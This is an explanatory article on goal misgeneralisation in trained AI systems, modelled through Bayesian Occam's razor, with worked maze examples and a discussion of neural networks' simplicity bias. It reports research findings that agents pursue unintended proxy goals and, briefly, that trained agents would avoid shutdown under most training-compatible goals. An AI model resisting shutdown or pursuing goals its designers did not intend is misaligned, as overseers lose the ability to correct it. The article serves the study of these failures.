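# Bayesian Occam's razor as a model of which goal a trained system adopts

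## What does it mean for training data to leave the goal open?

When two hypotheses fit the same data, Bayesian probability tends to favour the simpler one. This result is called Bayesian Occam's razor, and researchers in machine learning and AI safety use it to model how trained systems acquire goals. A neural network learns from a limited set of examples or rewards, and often several goals fit that set equally well. These goals call for different behaviour in new situations, where the network behaves as if it had adopted one of them. On the Bayesian account, this will be the simplest goal that fits, and the learner's make-up determines what counts as simple. If this account is right, designers could work out before deployment which goal a system is likely to pursue and whether it is the one they intended.

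The account starts from underdetermined training data, meaning data that two or more different goals or rules fit equally well.

### Cheese in the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) introduces a small maze environment that shows how such data arise. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) uses a simplified form of it. Walls surround an 11-by-11 grid of open squares, one holding a mouse and another a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, the only reward available. One possible training set has the cheese in the top-left corner of every maze.

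The mouse learns by reinforcement learning. It acts and receives rewards, and the training method adjusts its network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the maze. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" to mean a reward function. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ just below 1, cheese reached after T steps is worth γ^(T−1). The regret of a policy is how far its expected return falls short of the best achievable.

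The designers intend the goal "go to the cheese", but training fits "go to the corner" equally well. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so a mouse that starts d steps away and takes a shortest path earns γ^(d−1) under either goal, and a detour reduces this by the same amount under both. More training of the same kind cannot distinguish the two goals. There are 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place the mouse and cheese, and training includes only the 120 with the cheese in the corner, less than one per cent.

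A maze with the cheese elsewhere can serve as a disambiguating example, a case in which the competing goals call for different behaviour. If the mouse starts in the centre and the cheese is at the bottom right, a mouse seeking the cheese goes down and right, while one seeking the corner goes up and left. But moving the cheese does not always distinguish the goals. If the cheese lies on the top row between the mouse and the corner, the shortest path to the corner passes over it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore define a maze as failing to distinguish the goals when every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. The definition is deliberately one-sided, because what matters is whether training ever penalises pursuit of the wrong goal.

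The training distribution gives the probability of each situation, such as each kind of maze, occurring in training. The test distribution does the same for the situations the system meets afterwards. Problems arise when disambiguating mazes are rare or absent in training but common later.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two objectives have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. In one of their examples, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They can check its answers on temperature but have no measurement of sunshine. A system that reports its best estimate and one that gives the answer the developers would judge true can receive identical feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback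 about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

### Competence without the intended goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the agent played well. The experimenters then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

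Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin at test time, and more randomisation helped further. An agent blind to the coin would still sometimes bump into it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than the rate computed for such a blind agent, so the coin still had some influence on them.

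"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agent did, since it might have been heading for the wall. To test this, the experimenters made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the training method uses both an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the actor and critic fitted different unintended goals.

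This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from "goal misspecification", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for cases in which a developer or user gives a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In CoinRun and the maze, the reward is correct, since the system receives it for reaching the coin or the cheese wherever that is. A system that misgeneralises scores badly on a correct reward, whereas exploiting a misspecified reward produces a high score.

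Two definitions are standard. Langosco and colleagues restrict theirs to reinforcement learning and ask how an observer would best explain a recorded path through the environment. One explanation is an agent acting to maximise some reward function. The other is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or the possible devices:

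p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) · η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) · η(d)

Here η is the observer's prior weight on each reward function R or device d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is, on average, larger than the corresponding probability for devices. In a test of this definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. The calculation needs a sensible list of candidate goals, and the paper acknowledges that it becomes intractable in large environments.

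Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. They call a goal consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended goal.

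The two definitions differ in practice because Shah and colleagues require the system to be capable of the intended task. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner and could not find cheese in an unfamiliar square however much help it got. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the mouse acts purposefully and earns little reward, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The definition from Shah and colleagues also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was.

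### The set of goals that fit

The data leave open far more goals than the two that CoinRun suggests. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls the whole collection the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action that the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that function. For CoinRun, the paper names two types of member, reward functions for reaching the coin and reward functions for reaching the end of the level.

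Some differences among the goals that fit the training data are harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no optimal policy in any maze. The other differences matter, because rewards attached to states that training never visited can take any value without affecting the fit. In the cheese maze, training never visited 14,400 of the 14,520 arrangements, so a goal that sends the mouse to the corner in training and to the seventh square of the fourth row whenever the cheese is elsewhere fits as well as the two natural goals.

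Knowing only that a system's goal is in this set therefore tells us almost nothing about how it will act in new situations. We also need to know how likely each goal is. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training draws a goal from the set uniformly at random. From this and some further assumptions, they prove that a trained agent facing a new choice about shutdown will avoid shutdown under most goals in the set. They present the uniform draw as a simplification, and the CoinRun result counts against it as a general description of training. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour across training runs with different random starting points, but a uniform draw from so large a set would have given the runs widely different goals that observers had no names for.

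Inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, steered the runs to one answer. Shah and colleagues explain this using parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Two settings of the parameters can score equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. The model's inductive biases, together with random effects such as the starting values, determine which setting training reaches.

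### A goal as a description of behaviour

In this literature, saying that the mouse "adopted" the corner as its goal mostly means that the mouse goes there. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. A system's behavioural goal is the goal that best describes what the system does, and several goals may describe it equally well.

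One can measure such a goal from behaviour alone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. Training did not require the agents to make these choices consistently. Even so, the choices were predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This is good evidence that describing agents as having goals can compress and predict their behaviour, at least in a toy setting.

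A system's behaviour in training reveals little about what happens inside it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reserves the phrase "internally-represented goals" for a policy that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. How far existing networks do this without an explicit planning component is, according to the paper, an important open question. A mouse can reach the top-left corner without predicting anything, by always moving up or left until the walls stop it.

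To support a claim about what a network represents, researchers need to intervene on its activity as well as observe it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco's team had trained to move a mouse through mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. Among 128 channels at one stage of the network, they found 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity of those channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations by hand often sent the mouse to a square the experimenters had chosen.

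This is strong evidence that the network represents the cheese. But it is harder to say that the network adopted a single goal, because it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, partly depending on how near the cheese was.

Decoding information from a network is weaker evidence than changing its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid and could decode the target's rough location from its internal activity. When they altered the activity they had decoded, at a single layer, the model's moves did not change. They also argue that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed, since failure may come from inability and good behaviour may serve another goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025)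 goes further, arguing that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible. The Bayesian account does not need such a measurement, because its predictions concern behaviour in new situations.

### Where the prior comes in

Bayesian inference weighs hypotheses in the light of data. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), its probability before the data. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data D. The posterior P(h | D), its probability after the data, is proportional to the product of the two. For two hypotheses this gives

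P(corner | D) / P(cheese | D) = [P(D | corner) / P(D | cheese)] × [P(corner) / P(cheese)]

With the cheese always in the corner, both goals account for the rewards equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Suppose the prior favours the corner by four to one. After a million such mazes, the odds are still four to one. If the outcome of the next maze is a hundred times more probable under "cheese", the odds become twenty-five to one for the cheese. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels has an effect of this general kind, though almost any learner that responds to its failures would show something similar.

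This account applies Bayes' rule to the learner to predict which goal training will produce, whereas Langosco and colleagues apply it to an observer who infers a goal from a finished agent's behaviour. The learner's prior is over the policies that the network can compute, not over goals phrased in English, so the prior probability of "corner" is the combined probability of all the policies that go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

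Under the account to be tested, training acts roughly like Bayesian inference with a prior that gives more weight to simple goals. Goals that fit the training data equally well keep the relative weights the prior gave them. The trained system should therefore behave as if it pursued the simplest goal that fits the data, whether or not the designers intended that goal.

Langosco and colleagues already pointed towards this explanation. They expected agents to learn proxies that rely on features "simpler or more favored by the inductive biases of the model" than the intended goal, and Elliott and colleagues read a bias towards simplicity as the main cause they suggested. Another suggested cause was that a proxy might be rewarded more often during training, and such a proxy need not be simple. The simplicity explanation is easy to see in the maze, because a rule for reaching the corner can ignore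 the cheese, while a rule for reaching the cheese has to compare two positions.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that a Bayesian learner with limited data may prefer a simple, misaligned solution even to a complex, aligned one that fits the data somewhat better. The paper adds that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not necessarily find the parameters most probable under the posterior. SGD is the standard training method, and it adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on batches of data. Even if the prior strongly favours simple goals, the path that training takes could therefore lead the network to a different goal.

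## How does Bayesian inference penalise flexible hypotheses?

"Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" each predict exactly where the mouse will go, so comparing them took only one likelihood for each. Many hypotheses are less definite. "Go to one particular square" does not specify the square, and only one of the 121 choices fits the training mazes. The parameters of a hypothesis are whatever it leaves unspecified, and a setting is one choice of values for all of them. Bayesian inference scores a hypothesis by its average likelihood over all its settings, which is low for a hypothesis that could have fitted almost any data.

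### Averaging over the settings

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, set out this method for researchers working on neural networks, building on work by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in the 1930s. He separates two levels of inference. The first assumes that a hypothesis H is true and works out which values of its parameters w are probable given the data D:

P(w | D, H) = P(D | w, H) · P(w | H) / P(D | H)

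The denominator is the same for every w, so the first level can ignore it. The second level compares whole hypotheses, and there the same quantity serves as the likelihood of H:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) · P(w | H) dw

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of producing the data by drawing a parameter setting at random from the prior and then generating data from that setting. It is an average over all the settings, weighted by the prior, so one excellent setting among thousands of poor ones adds little to it.

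Bayesian inference penalises flexible hypotheses because the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible data sets must add up to 1. A hypothesis compatible with only a few data sets can give each of them a high probability, while one compatible with many has to divide the same total among more of them. If both could have produced the observed data, the less flexible one will usually have given those data a higher probability. The penalty applies even if the two hypotheses start with equal prior probabilities.

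MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number equals the previous one plus a fixed integer. Another is that each number equals cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and c, d and e are fractions. Both fit perfectly, since adding 4 gives the sequence and so does −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. The next number is 15 under the first rule and about −19.9 under the second.

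Suppose the first number and the number added could each be any integer from −50 to 50. Only one pair of values gives the observed sequence, so the evidence for the "add" rule is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. For the cubic rule, MacKay allows each fraction a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. There are four ways of writing the right value of c, four for d and two for e, and the evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favour the "add" rule by about forty million to one.

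### The Occam factor

When parameters can take any real value, the integral rarely has an exact solution. MacKay approximates it with Laplace's method, which replaces the area under a peaked curve with the area under a bell curve of the same height and curvature.

Take a hypothesis with one parameter. The quantity inside the integral often has a single sharp peak, at the most probable value w*. Its logarithm has zero slope there, so close to the peak the logarithm is roughly its highest value minus ½A(w − w*)², where A measures how sharply the curve bends. The curve itself is then approximately a bell curve, and its area is its height times √(2π/A). Writing σ_post for this width gives

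P(D | H) ≈ P(D | w*, H) × P(w* | H) · σ_post

If the prior is uniform over a range of width σ_prior, then P(w* | H) is 1/σ_prior, and the result becomes

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (σ_post / σ_prior)

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width. If the prior allows a parameter any value between 0 and 100, and the data narrow this to a band of width 1, the Occam factor is 1/100. MacKay suggests thinking of the hypothesis as 100 submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. A second hypothesis with the same parameter but a prior range of 10 would have an Occam factor of 1/10, so hypotheses with the same number of parameters can receive very different penalties.

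With k parameters, the width becomes a volume, A becomes a matrix of second derivatives, and the Occam factor is P(w* | H) · (2π)^(k/2) / √(det A). This factor falls when the data restrict many parameters to narrow ranges, and it falls most for hypotheses that need fine tuning.

Parameters that the data leave free do not lower the evidence. MacKay shows this with a picture of a tree trunk with part of a box visible on either side. There may be one box behind the tree, or two of the same height and colour. With 20 possible heights and 16 possible colours, the evidence for two boxes, relative to the one-box hypothesis, is divided by 20 because the heights match and by 16 because the colours match. Each box must also have an edge hidden from view, but about half the possible positions satisfy this, so the evidence is divided by only 2 for each box. Another parameter specifies which box is nearer,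 and since either answer fits the picture, it does not lower the evidence. The product of these factors is 1,280, which MacKay rounds to odds of 1,000 to 1 for a single box.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the size of the penalty. This matters for neural networks with millions of parameters. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that Bayesian models with many parameters can predict well even though the evidence shifts the posterior towards less complex models.

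The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does use the raw count. As the number of data points n grows, the posterior width of each well-determined parameter shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so k such parameters reduce the evidence by a factor of about n^(k/2). Dropping every other part of the Occam factor gives

log P(D | H) ≈ log P(D | ŵ, H) − (k/2) · log n

where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, call this a crude approximation, since it ignores the prior and how far the data have narrowed each parameter. For neural networks even the Laplace approximation behind it breaks down, because many different settings compute the same function.

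One can also express the evidence as a message length. In the best possible code, a message identifying an event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 takes about 13 bits under the "add" rule and about 39 under the cubic one. The difference of about 25 bits corresponds to the odds of forty million to one. The minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest message, is in this sense another form of Bayesian comparison. MacKay considers it useful for teaching but sees no advantage over working with probabilities directly.

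### Two sources of a preference for simplicity

The posterior odds between two hypotheses are now a product of three ratios:

posterior odds = (ratio of priors) × (ratio of best fits) × (ratio of Occam factors)

When both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, the middle ratio is 1, so the comparison depends on the priors and the Occam factors, both of which can favour simplicity. The prior P(H) can give less weight to complicated hypotheses from the start, for instance according to the length of the computer program needed to express them. MacKay calls this "a second sort of Occam's razor" and leaves it out of his 1992 analysis. The Occam factor penalises a hypothesis according to how much of its parameter space the data rule out.

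The Occam factor alone does not rule out a hypothesis tailored to the data. The physicist E. T. Jaynes described an extreme case, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, according to which the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be. It has no free parameters and gives the data a probability of 1, so no other hypothesis can have higher evidence. MacKay answers that Sure Thing belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for every possible data set, so each deserves a correspondingly tiny prior.

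The maze also has Sure Things, such as the goal mentioned earlier that sends the mouse to the corner whenever the cheese is there, and otherwise to the seventh square of the fourth row. Treated as its own hypothesis, this goal has no free parameters and fits the training mazes perfectly, so its evidence is 1 and only a low prior can count against it. We could instead treat it as one setting of a very flexible hypothesis, a table that lists a destination for each of the 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese. Training on all 120 corner mazes fixes 120 entries and leaves the rest free. With 121 possible destinations per entry, the evidence for the table is 121⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵⁰. The hypothesis "go to one fixed square" has only one entry to fix, so its evidence is 1/121.

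The odd goal ends up with very little weight under either treatment. In the first case the penalty comes from the prior. In the second it comes from the Occam factor and from the small share of the table's posterior that falls on this one setting. Where the penalty appears therefore depends partly on how we group the possibilities into hypotheses, but the learner's behaviour depends on the total weight of the policies consistent with the data.

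MacKay expected the evidence to matter more than the prior over hypotheses once data are plentiful. This holds when further data keep narrowing a real-valued parameter, but not for two goals that fit the training data equally well. Once the first few mazes have shown which square matters under one goal and which object matters under the other, adding more mazes of the same kind does not change either Occam factor.

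### The maze, worked through

To keep the likelihoods simple, suppose that the learner sees a record of where an expert mouse ended up in each maze, and that the expert never errs. Suppose also that each maze contains three other kinds of object besides the cheese, scattered at random but never in the corner. The learner considers two hypotheses with equal prior probabilities:

- The expert goes to one fixed square. There are 121 settings, of which one fits, so the evidence is 1/121.
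- The expert goes to one kind of object. There are four settings, of which one fits, so the evidence is 1/4.

The ratio is 121/4, so the evidence favours the cheese by about 30 to 1. But networks trained on mazes where the cheese is always in the corner generally learn to go to the corner.

The calculation is correct for the hypotheses as stated, but a network need not represent places as a list of 121 squares. It might have a tendency to move in one of four diagonal directions until the walls stop it, which gives four settings and evidence of 1/4. The network also probably doesn't start out with a concept of "cheese". If it has to identify the object by ten yes-or-no visual features, there are 1,024 possible combinations, of which one fits, so the evidence is 1/1,024.

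| How the learner encodes places | How it encodes objects | Odds from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 121 squares | 4 kinds | 30 to 1 for the cheese |
| 4 diagonal directions | 4 kinds | even |
| 4 diagonal directions | 1,024 combinations of features | 256 to 1 for the corner |

MacKay holds that the details of the parameter prior do not affect the direction of the Occam penalty. This is convincing for the number sequence, where the cubic rule has more parameters than its rival and each has a wide range, but it does not hold for the maze, where the direction changes with the encoding. Fortuin (2026) argues in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* that simplicity has no practical universal definition, because any definition is relative to a prior belief or a system of representation. Even Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, depends on the programming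 language up to an additive constant, and it is uncomputable in general. To predict which goal a network will adopt, we need to know what is simple for that network, and we can learn little about that from the English phrases "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese".

A single example that distinguishes the two goals can outweigh these differences. Suppose the expert now misses its target 1% of the time, ending up in any of the other 120 squares with equal probability. In the next maze the cheese is away from the corner, and the expert goes to the cheese. The probability of this was 0.99 if the expert was seeking the cheese. If it was seeking the corner, it reached that square by mistake, with a probability of 0.01/120, or 1 in 12,000. The episode therefore multiplies the odds for the cheese by 0.99 × 12,000, or about 12,000. Even a learner that began at 256 to 1 for the corner would now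 favour the cheese by about 46 to 1. With an error rate of 10%, the multiplier falls to 1,080, which still reverses the odds.

Disambiguating levels seem to be less decisive in real training. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels produced about 2,000 such levels, yet agents trained with a higher percentage did better still. A learner that followed the calculation above would have learned almost nothing more after the first few. Either the network's initial odds against the coin were much higher than any in the table, or training does not weight examples according to Bayes' rule.

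### When narrow concepts gain with every example

Another effect resembles Occam's razor but has a different source. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who studied how people learn a concept from a few positive examples, called it the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the true concept, then a concept h containing |h| items gives each of its members a probability of 1/|h|. For n independent examples that all belong to h,

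P(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Suppose someone draws the numbers 10, 40, 70 and 20 from an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100. The set could be the even numbers, which has 50 members, or the multiples of ten, which has 10. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller set by 5, so four examples multiply them by 625. It would be a strange coincidence for four random even numbers all to be multiples of ten.

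Neither concept has free parameters, so there is no Occam factor. The effect comes entirely from the likelihood and grows with each example, whereas the factor of 1/121 in the maze applies only once. A narrow concept also doesn't have to be simple. "Multiples of ten except 30" takes longer to describe than "multiples of ten", but it has nine members instead of ten, so its relative likelihood grows by a factor of 10/9 with every example that is not 30. Only the prior counts against it, and if 30 never appears, the likelihood will eventually outweigh any fixed prior.

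The principle also depends on how the examples arise. If a teacher picks numbers without regard to the concept and then states whether each belongs, every concept that agrees with the answers gives them a probability of 1, so narrower concepts lose their advantage. The maze is closer to this case. Both goals predict where the mouse will go in a given maze, but neither predicts which mazes will occur, so more corner mazes don't favour the narrower goal. A model trained to predict whole texts differs because it assigns probabilities to the examples themselves.

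### Fitting the prior and predicting new data

High evidence is often taken as a sign that a model will predict well. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this confuses two questions. The evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, before any learning. Someone choosing between trained models wants to know how probable new data are under the posterior, after learning. The two can come apart, as the rules of probability make clear when we split the evidence into a sum over the data points:

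log P(D | H) = log P(D₁ | H) + log P(D₂ | D₁, H) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁, H)

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of terms, each measuring how well the model predicts one data point from those before it. The late terms resemble a test of the trained model, but the early ones, which score predictions made from little or no data, carry equal weight in the sum.

Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log evidence equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores over every possible size of held-out set, including the case where the model has no training data. In one of their examples, 100 data points came from a sloping line with noise, and the candidate models included a constant and a straight line. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the slope,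 the evidence favoured the line over the constant by about 26 to 1. With a variance of 10,000, it favoured the constant by about 7 to 1. The wider prior lowered the line's Occam factor but barely changed its predictions after training.

Lotfi and colleagues show a stronger case of the same problem. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that allowed nine frequencies with one that allowed three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9 against 53.8 for the simpler model, which gives odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the simpler model. The simpler model had higher evidence until there were about 300 data points. Flexibility itself was not the cause, because the nine-frequency model did well on both evidence and fit when its prior made higher frequencies weaker,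 as they were in the process that generated the data.

They also compared 25 image-classification networks. Evidence correlated positively with test accuracy under a narrow prior on the weights, but the correlation became negative as the prior widened, although the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy. This result is less clean than the one with waves because they had to use the Laplace approximation to estimate the evidence for the networks, whereas they could compute it exactly for the waves.

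Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms of the sum and scores only the predictions made after some learning:

log P(Dₘ, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁, H)

Fong and Holmes had proposed a very similar method, with a "preparatory" phase of training before scoring begins, and in their example it identified the straight line under every prior they tried. In the experiment with waves, the nine-frequency model scored higher on the conditional version, and across the image networks the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy whether the prior was wide or narrow. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the conditional version resembles cross-validation and don't consider this a defect. They also acknowledge that tuning a model with it can still cause overfitting.

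Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional version can fail in the same way when data are scarce. One model may have a prior that suits the data but be unable to represent the true process closely, while another has an unsuitable prior but eventually comes closer. The first will predict better until the second has seen enough data to overtake it. Scoring the models over part of the learning curve can then favour the one that generalises worse, as Kirsch demonstrates on a simple binary regression task. Dropping more of the early terms reduces this risk but leaves fewer data points to score.

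None of this is an objection to using the evidence to compare fixed hypotheses, which Lotfi and colleagues consider its proper use. Their example is Mercury's orbit. General relativity allowed almost no orbit other than the one astronomers observed, so it has much higher evidence than rivals that could have fit many orbits, such as an undiscovered planet.

The Bayesian account of goals also uses the evidence to predict how much posterior weight each goal will have in the learner, so it has to keep the early terms. In the first corner maze, "one fixed square" gives the expert's destination a probability of 1/121 and "one kind of object" gives it 1/4. Both hypotheses predict every corner maze perfectly after that, so the whole 30 to 1 preference for "one kind of object" comes from the first example. The conditional marginal likelihood leaves that example out and scores the two as equal, but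 a Bayesian learner would carry the preference into every later maze. The size of the preference depends on the learner's prior, which for a neural network comes from its architecture and random starting weights.

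## Which functions does a neural network favour before training?

A neural network with random weights already computes some function of its inputs. If we draw the weights many times, some functions turn up far more often than others. The function prior is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function. If training acts roughly like Bayesian inference, this prior determines which goal the network is likely to adopt when several fit the training data equally well.

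### From weights to functions

Each setting θ of a network's parameters makes it compute one function f_θ, which assigns an output to every input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the link from θ to f_θ the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function. The prior probability of a function f is the share of settings that produce it, weighted by the distribution P_par from which the starting weights come:

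P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] · P_par(θ) dθ

The bracketed term is 1 if the network computes f with parameters θ, and 0 otherwise. A function has a high prior probability if the weights can vary a lot without changing it. The function prior therefore already includes the Occam factor, which penalises functions that need finely tuned weights.

This prior also determines the evidence for a training set S, which is the sum of P(f) over every function f that fits S. This sum is the probability that a network with random weights gets every training example right.

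Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior directly, using a network small enough for the same function to appear more than once in a sample. The network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returned 0 or 1. It had two layers of 40 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The seven inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly contain no function twice.

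In the sample of ten billion networks, some functions appeared many times. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common accounted for about one network in 89. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although most of that range is extrapolation. The results were nearly the same whether the weights were drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution.

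### Why complex functions are improbable

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of patterns and needs fewer entries when the string is repetitive. Every high-probability function had low complexity on this measure. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

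They explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the maximum possible probability by a constant factor.

The bound follows because the best code identifies f with a message of −log₂ P(f) bits. Anyone who knows the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights could in principle work out all the probabilities and reconstruct the code. A description of the architecture followed by the message is thus one way of describing f, and the shortest description can be no longer:

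K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c

The probability P(f) that a network computes a function f before training satisfies P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the constant c covers the architecture and the decoding procedure. The constants a and b appear when a practical measure such as Lempel-Ziv replaces Kolmogorov complexity.

The bound is informative only if c is small compared with K(f). This is plausible for neural networks, because a short program can specify the layers no matter how many weights they contain. The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it doesn't show that any particular simple function is common. It doesn't prove that a network is biased either, since a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. The evidence that simple functions are common comes mainly from the sampling.

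For larger networks the evidence is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and labelled them with a four-layer network under 250 random settings of its weights. Labellings with a higher estimated probability had fewer class boundaries close to the images. The probabilities had to be estimated because no labelling of 1,000 images would ever recur in a sample.

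Some of this bias towards simplicity is a bias towards functions that give the same answer to most inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the bias towards these lopsided functions grows with the number of ReLU layers. Lopsided functions are easy to compress, but they are only one kind of simple function.

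When the target is simple, the function prior can make the evidence surprisingly large. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the share of parameter space that fits the data may be big enough for random guessing to find a fitting network within a few tries. High evidence also limits the error on new data. If a learner samples from the posterior after m examples, its error rate is at most roughly −ln P(S)/m, where P(S) is the evidence. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed a more careful version of this limit for two-class tasks with 10,000 training images. For a convolutional network, the limit was 13.4% on handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where it was 32.0%. These limits are loose, but they put the tasks in the right order. They are consistent with Lotfi and colleagues' finding that a model with lower evidence can predict better,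 because a model with a higher limit on its error can still have a lower actual error.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

To test whether the bias causes good generalisation, researchers have to change it and measure how generalisation changes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They used ten layers and drew the weights from a bell curve whose width they set with a parameter σ_w. At σ_w = 1, the function prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the network was in the "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can receive unrelated outputs.

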